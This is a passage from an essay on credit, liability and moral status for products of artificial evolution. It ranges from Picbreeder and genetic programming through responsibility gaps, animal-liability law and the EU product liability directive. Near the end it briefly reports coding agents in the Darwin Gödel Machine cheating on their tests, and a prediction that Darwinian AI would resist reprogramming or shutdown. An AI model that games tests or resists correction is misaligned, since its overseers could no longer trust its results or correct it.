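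In 2007, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues at the University of Central Florida opened Picbreeder, a public website that spread the selection across even more people. Users breed pictures by picking the ones they like, as with Dawkins's biomorphs, but they can also publish a picture for others to continue breeding from. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Joel Lehman describe how Stanley started from an alien's face that another user had bred. After some generations the eyes had moved down and looked like wheels, and he ended up with a car, though he had not been trying to breed one. The site's researchers later tried to evolve some of its pictures again by scoring candidates on how closely they resembled the finished picture, and mostly failed.

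Stanley's claim to the car is stronger than a claim based on prompts alone. Each picture he chose became the parent of what he saw next, whereas one roll of the dice has no effect on the next. This is somewhat like an artist reacting to a half-finished canvas. But Stanley could not move a wheel to the left, only wait for a picture in which it had moved. The wheels also came from eyes that another user had bred. If American courts follow the Copyright Office, he probably has no copyright in the car, but no court has decided a case like his.

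Under a British statute of 1988, if a computer generates a work that has no human author, the author is whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". That could be Stanley's team, which built the software, or the user who bred the picture. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the government asked whether to abolish the rule, partly because it is unclear.

### Prizes and scientific papers

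Since 2004, a conference on evolutionary computing has given annual prizes for evolved results that compete with those of human experts. A result can qualify in eight ways, such as matching a patented invention, improving on the latest human solution to a long-standing problem, or meriting publication whether or not a machine produced it. *36 Human-Competitive Results Produced by Genetic Programming* credits Koza's tuning rules with meeting six of the criteria. The criteria compare the product with human work and largely ignore how much the researchers contributed, but the researchers receive the prize money.

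In their mathematical work with AlphaEvolve, Georgiev and colleagues credit the system with discovering constructions, but they call the choice of scoring code, which people usually make, critical to the results. They also acknowledge that human experts could probably have matched some of the improvements by more traditional methods.

Their clearest example concerns the finite field Kakeya problem, which asks how small a set of points can be if it contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a general construction. A second AI system, Deep Think, proved that it was correct and derived a formula for its size, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer can check. On a related problem, a construction from AlphaEvolve inspired Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians, to write a separate paper, and the same happened with another problem. The paper credits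 the systems by name for particular steps but lists only the four mathematicians as authors.

This is consistent with the rules of scientific publishing. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, advised in 2023 that chatbots should not be authors because they can't take responsibility for a paper's accuracy and integrity. Under this rule, having the idea is not enough for authorship. An author list is therefore weak evidence of who found what, and it may become weaker. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Aletheia has produced several papers with minimal human intervention.

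### How people allot credit

The public also assigns credit, and its judgments are easy to influence. In 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with a neural network, for $432,500. The money went to Obvious, a group of French artists, who had used code that another artist, Robbie Barrat, had shared online. Barrat had relied on a method that academic researchers had invented. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein, Levine and colleagues asked people how they would divide credit and responsibility in cases like this. People who saw an AI system as more humanlike divided the credit differently from those who saw it as less so.

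The researchers then varied only the description of the AI, presenting it to some participants as a tool that an artist used and to others as an agent that created the work. Describing it as an agent made it seem more humanlike and moved some of the credit away from the artist. Participants judged short stories with nothing at stake, so the experiment can't show what a prize committee or a court would do. But the result is a reason to be wary of phrases such as "nonhuman designer" and "automated invention machine", which may change who gets the credit without adding facts about who did what.

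The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm think there may sometimes be no one to credit. In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, they argue that a valuable result is a person's achievement only if it comes from their own effort and skill. As machines take over the difficult parts of a job, the results may improve while the workers have less to be proud of. They call this an achievement gap, the counterpart of a responsibility gap, in which something bad happens and nobody can fairly be blamed. They worry about it mainly because achievement is part of what makes work meaningful.

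Evolved products don't automatically create such a gap. NASA's engineers spent months on a difficult problem and got an antenna that worked. That was an achievement, even though they didn't choose the antenna's bends. Koza's achievement was arguably the method more than any single controller. A gap is more plausible when the person does little. If someone types a one-line request and an automated search returns a better tuning rule, the rule may be as valuable as Koza's, but that person has done almost nothing difficult. The people who built the search did something difficult, but they may never have heard of the problem.

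A patent office doesn't have to find that anyone achieved something to grant a patent, since patents exist partly to encourage people to develop and disclose inventions. This is one reason Ryan Abbott, who led Thaler's patent cases, wanted offices to list the machine as the inventor and its owner as the owner of the patent. He argued that letting people take credit for inventions they didn't make devalues the work of those who do make them. The courts still required a patent's owner to have invented the product or to have derived the right from someone who did. That gives anyone seeking a patent on an evolved product a strong incentive to describe their own part in it as generously as they can.

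## Who answers for harm, and what creators owe to what they evolve

If an evolved controller injures someone, the engineers who patented it have a reason to say that nobody could have known what the run would produce. Andreas Matthias thought in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this claim may well be true of machines that learn or evolve.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias starts from the idea that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating instructions pass control from the maker to the user. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down their house is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

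One of his examples of a machine that doesn't fit this arrangement is AIBO, Sony's toy robot dog. He imagines a version that adjusts its own gait, learns to gallop because it saves battery power, and injures a small child while galloping round an apartment. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on. Matthias suggests that perhaps nobody is responsible. The example is plausible, since he cites experiments by Gregory Hornby, who later worked on NASA's antenna, in evolving AIBO's gait.

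Matthias ranks methods of programming by how much control the programmer gives up. Someone who writes a conventional program chooses every instruction and can find and fix any error. The builder of an expert system, which reasons from written rules, can still read the rules and correct them. Someone who trains a neural network can only test it. With a genetic algorithm, the programmer still defines the symbols that make up a solution, but with genetic programming, Matthias writes, "he loses even this minimal amount of control". The programmer has then changed from a coder into a "creator of software organisms".

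He is wrong about that last step. Koza's list of what a person must specify before a run includes the elementary operations that the evolving programs may use, and these are also a set of symbols. Engineers also usually end the run before anyone uses the result. Nobody had the numbers in Koza's tuning rules in mind beforehand, but they don't change after the run, and anyone can test them for as long as they like. In another of Matthias's examples, the elevators of an office tower keep learning from the building's traffic, so no test before the sale can cover everything they will do. His argument is stronger for products that keep changing than for products that evolved but no longer change.

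### Choosing a method that nobody can predict

An obvious reply is that using an unpredictable method is itself a choice. People blame drunk drivers for deciding to drive, even if they were unable to control the car when it crashed. Matthias partly anticipates this reply in a footnote, where he allows that a company might be responsible for selling learning elevators if it did not advertise the dangers properly, but adds that there may have been no safe alternative. He thinks tasks such as traffic control, medical diagnosis and planetary exploration are too complicated for simple programs, and that most people would not want to give them up.

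This shows that the choice can be justified, but someone still made it. The justification is much stronger for a Mars rover than for a toy dog.

The creators may also have foreseen more than Matthias allows. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the gallop, but a robot that is rewarded for saving power and not penalised for moving fast near children is likely to do something its makers would not want. Negligence law often requires no more foresight than this. In the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and exploded, and a boy was badly burned. The House of Lords accepted that nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but still found in the boy's favour because the workmen could have foreseen that a lamp might burn a child.

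Creators may score for safety, test thoroughly, and still produce a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect. It would be unfair to blame them. Matthias accepts that nobody is responsible for some ordinary accidents also, such as when a technician steering a Mars rover from Earth loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. He says society bears the cost of such accidents, and mentions taxes and insurance as ways to spread it. He worries that learning machines will make these cases common, which is a good reason to decide in advance who pays.

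Matthias has looked for other ways to close the gap. In *From coder to creator* (2009), he proposed criteria for a purely legal kind of responsibility that machines themselves might bear. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, a concern more about corporate power than about prediction.

### Liability for animals

People have kept animals for thousands of years without being able to predict everything the animals do, and the law has long made some keepers pay for harm even if they were not careless. Under England's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a dangerous species such as a tiger is liable for the harm it does, with few exceptions, however securely it was caged. Broadly, the keeper of a dog or a horse is liable without fault only for harm caused by a dangerous characteristic the keeper knew about. Many American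 states are stricter about dogs and make owners pay even for a first bite.

English courts judge whether an animal is dangerous by its species rather than its individual temperament. In a 1957 case, a small dog frightened a trained circus elephant, which knocked down a booth and injured a performer. The judge accepted that the elephant was tame but held the circus liable because the law classed elephants as dangerous.

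The legal distinction between domestic and wild animals depends mostly on what people know about a kind of animal. The law can be lenient to dog owners because everyone has long experience of dogs. Boudry and Friederich call evolved systems "domesticated" as long as people control which variants reproduce. But a newly evolved program may belong to no familiar kind, even if its creators control every copy, so it would make sense for the law to treat it more like a tiger until people have some experience of it.

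A zoo is liable if its tiger injures someone, even though it didn't design the tiger, because it chose to keep the animal and is in the best position to build the fence. So even if nobody designed an evolved product, that need not be a defence when the product causes harm.

### Software that changes after it is sold

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies liability without fault to software. An injured person must prove that they suffered damage, that the product was defective, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect. In deciding this, courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to learn or acquire new features after it reaches the market.

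The directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, describe a case close to Matthias's galloping robot. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, a manufacturer that gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. To be liable by this standard, the manufacturer must have designed the product to have that ability, but need not have designed the behaviour itself.

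Matthias and the directive mean different things by "control". For Matthias, a manufacturer loses control when it can no longer predict what the machine will do. Under the directive, a manufacturer has control while it can still supply updates, or when it makes, authorises or consents to a change in the product. A company can therefore have control, in the directive's sense, of a program whose behaviour it cannot predict.

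This definition matters because manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They can't do so if the defect comes from software within their control or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. The recitals also treat an AI system that has changed substantially through continuous learning as a product that entered the market when it changed.

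Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others counts as its manufacturer. A company that took a publicly available AI model, evolved it further and sold the result could therefore be liable for it. The company would not have to be the designer in any philosophical sense, because the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes companies that have someone else design a product and companies that merely put their name on one.

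The directive also helps people injured by products that nobody fully understands. Someone injured because a circuit like Thompson's failed could hardly prove what had gone wrong inside it, since Thompson himself could not fully explain how it worked. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume there was one unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

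One of the defences is a narrower version of Matthias's argument. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what this manufacturer foresaw. It would not cover a circuit that stopped working in the cold, because someone could have tested it in the cold. It could cover a fault so rare that no feasible test would reveal it, although courts may disagree about how much testing is feasible.

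The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed and supplied outside commercial activity. It compensates only natural persons, so a company such as Hugging Face could not claim under it for a break-in by another company's agents.

The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026 (after 9 December, before a correction in May 2026). Each member state has to pass its own law to put them into effect. With less than four months left, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Another twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

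Other states were slower. On 4 December, Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), published the same day, noted that Ireland had not published a draft, although the responsible department had indicated it would meet the deadline. If a state is late, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive against a private company and has to rely on the older national law.

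National laws will also differ on the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, because the directive lets states depart from it. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany will keep it except for products of genetic engineering.

### Less credit, but not less blame

A company that takes credit for an evolved product but refuses blame for the harm the product does may deserve the blame and not the credit. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argued in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023) that people can deserve blame for a bad result merely because they were careless, but deserve credit for a good one only if they showed some effort or talent, or made some sacrifice. Someone who does very little can therefore deserve blame for a bad result without being able to claim credit for a good one.

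In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested how people actually assign credit and blame. They collected usable answers from 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Each participant read about Robin, who produced a blog post, skimmed it and published it. The post either helped many people or spread harmful disinformation. Robin had written it by hand, used a standard language model, or used a model further trained on Robin's own past writing. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

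Robin got more blame for the harmful post than credit for the helpful one in every condition and country. This doesn't show much about AI, because it was also true when Robin wrote the post by hand, and the researchers warn that ratings of credit and blame may not be directly comparable. The better evidence comes from looking at each separately. Using the standard model instead of writing by hand lowered Robin's credit by about 19 points in Britain, 25 in the United States and 12 in China. It did not significantly change the blame in the United States or China, and in Britain it raised the blame by about 11 points. (A programming error spoiled the comparison with handwriting in Singapore.)

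People did not give Robin significantly less credit for using a model trained on Robin's own writing than for writing by hand. Perhaps they gave credit for the earlier work that had gone into the model. If so, they might also give more credit to NASA's engineers, who spent months on their scoring rules, than to someone who typed a one-line request. But the experiment is a poor guide to how people would judge careful creators, because Robin barely read the post before publishing it and was using a system that other people had built.

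### What creators owe to a being they did not plan

If an evolutionary run produced something that could itself be wronged, its creators might owe something to it as well as to any people it harmed. Nobody has shown that any evolved program or circuit can be wronged, so the question is hypothetical.

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that one being deserves less moral consideration than another only if some relevant difference between them explains why. Some possible AI systems would not differ from humans in any relevant way, such as in their capacity for joy and suffering, so they would deserve similar consideration. Being made of different material, or made by people, is not a relevant difference.

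Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that creators would owe such a system more than they owe a human stranger, because they would be responsible both for its existence and for what it is like. If it were miserable, that would probably be due to how they had made it or looked after it. One objection is that the system would owe its existence to its creators, who could therefore do what they liked with it. Schwitzgebel and Garza answer with the example of a couple who have a son, give him a happy childhood and then painlessly kill him because they no longer want the expense. The boy would not have existed without his parents, but that doesn't give them the right to kill him.

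Evolution seems to weaken the part of this argument about what the being is like. If nobody chose the trait that makes it miserable, its creators can say they did not make it that way.

Parents don't choose most of their children's traits either. If a child has a painful illness that nobody expected, the parents don't owe the child less care, and most people would say they owe more. So people who are responsible for a dependent being's existence seem to owe it care, even if they aren't responsible for its traits.

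Some philosophers think parents have these duties because they accept them, not because they cause a child to exist. They can point to sperm donors, who help cause a child's existence but usually have no duty to bring it up. On this view, researchers who wanted a better circuit and accidentally produced something that could suffer never took on a parent's role. But donors can leave a child's care to somebody else who has agreed to provide it, while probably nobody else would look after what the researchers had made. Courts also routinely order fathers to support children they did not mean to have.

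Creators also have more influence over traits than parents do. Pug breeders selected for flat faces, and the resulting dogs often struggle to breathe. The breeders presumably did not want this, but they could see it and could have bred from less affected dogs. Creators can reasonably excuse a harmful trait by saying they did not choose it when it first appears, but that excuse is poor if the trait is still there fifty generations later.

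The comparison with parents fails because selection discards most of the candidates it produces. Thompson's run produced about 245,000 offspring, 49 in each of 5,000 generations, and kept one final circuit. That was harmless because circuits can't suffer. If the candidates could suffer, or had a claim to go on living, the creators would wrong almost all of them by using this method, however well they treated the winner. Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend that people avoid making systems whose moral status is unclear. This advice is hard to follow with evolution, because the creators may not know what they are making until they have made a great many of them.

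### Whether selection gives a system interests

These duties depend on the system having interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. Being a product of selection may be enough to give it interests.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that genes have interests, in a sense that requires no consciousness, because their future numbers depend on what they do. A moth with deceptive wing markings doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, but the genes for the markings spread when the deception works. A language model in use has nothing comparable at stake, because its future copies don't depend on whether it deceives anyone. Boudry therefore thinks such models only appear to deceive. He contrasts the drives of evolved creatures, such as self-preservation, with the narrow goals people program into software.

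By this standard, ordinary training gives a system no interests, but artificial evolution might. Ray's parasites left more copies when they exploited their hosts. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents that scored well were more likely to have offspring. An agent that cheated on its test therefore had something at stake in Boudry's sense, even though people had set up the test. Boudry and Friederich expect that AI systems produced by truly Darwinian competition would resist attempts to reprogram them or switch them off.

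However, Boudry is asking what a system is likely to do, not what anyone owes it. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies. This spreads its genes, but it is hard to see how dying is good for the fish. If the interests that selection creates belong to genes, or to Thompson's 1,800-bit string, they don't automatically belong to the animal or the circuit, and nobody thinks people have duties to a string of bits.

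In *The good of non-sentient entities* (2013), John Basl and Ronald Sandler tried to show that selection can give a thing a morally relevant kind of interest. Many environmental philosophers believe that a tree has a good of its own, because drought is bad for it even though it feels nothing. Basl and Sandler explain this good by the proper functions of the tree's parts (what the parts are for), which come from their history of selection. They argue that organisms engineered in a laboratory can have a good on the same basis. They accept the awkward consequence that ordinary artifacts have a good too, since their parts are also for something.

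Evolved artifacts fit this account better than most artifacts do, since they literally have a history of selection. When Thompson held a light bulb near his chip and the output began to flicker, the heat was, on this account, bad for the circuit as well as for his results. But the account has strange implications for products that score well in ways their creators did not intend. For the robots that sprinted and then crashed, selection favoured covering a lot of ground before falling. If that history fixes what is good for such a robot, an engineer who taught it to walk steadily would be acting against its good.

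The account also makes too much depend on the past. Suppose one of Thompson's 50 random strings had happened to be identical to the string that won 5,000 generations later. The two circuits would work the same way on the same chip, but only the later one would have a selection history, so on this account only it would have a good of its own. It is hard to believe that people could owe something to one circuit and nothing to the other.

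One response is that artifacts do have a good, but that it doesn't matter morally. Basl took roughly this line in *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019), where he concluded that the good of organisms that can't feel doesn't matter morally either. This leads to the older view that only sentience matters. Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that a schoolboy who kicks a stone along the road does nothing against its interests, because it can't suffer, but that a mouse does have an interest in not being kicked.

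If that is right, whether a being evolved, was designed or came about by chance matters only as evidence of whether it feels anything. For animals, this evidence is quite good. Pain helps people avoid injury, and other mammals share our ancestry and have similar nervous systems, so it would be surprising if they didn't feel pain too. An evolved program doesn't share our ancestry. Selection might make it very good at avoiding damage without making it feel anything, just as a thermostat can keep a room from overheating without feeling hot.

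An evolutionary origin could still make some behaviour better evidence of feeling. When a chatbot declares its love, Boudry sees only the appearance of romantic feeling, and the model did learn from a great deal of human writing about love. But imitation could not explain the behaviour of programs that had never encountered human language and evolved to act somewhat like injured animals, for example by guarding a damaged part and giving up rewards to protect it. That behaviour would be some evidence of feeling, though far from proof. It would be much weaker evidence if people had selected the programs for seeming to be in pain.
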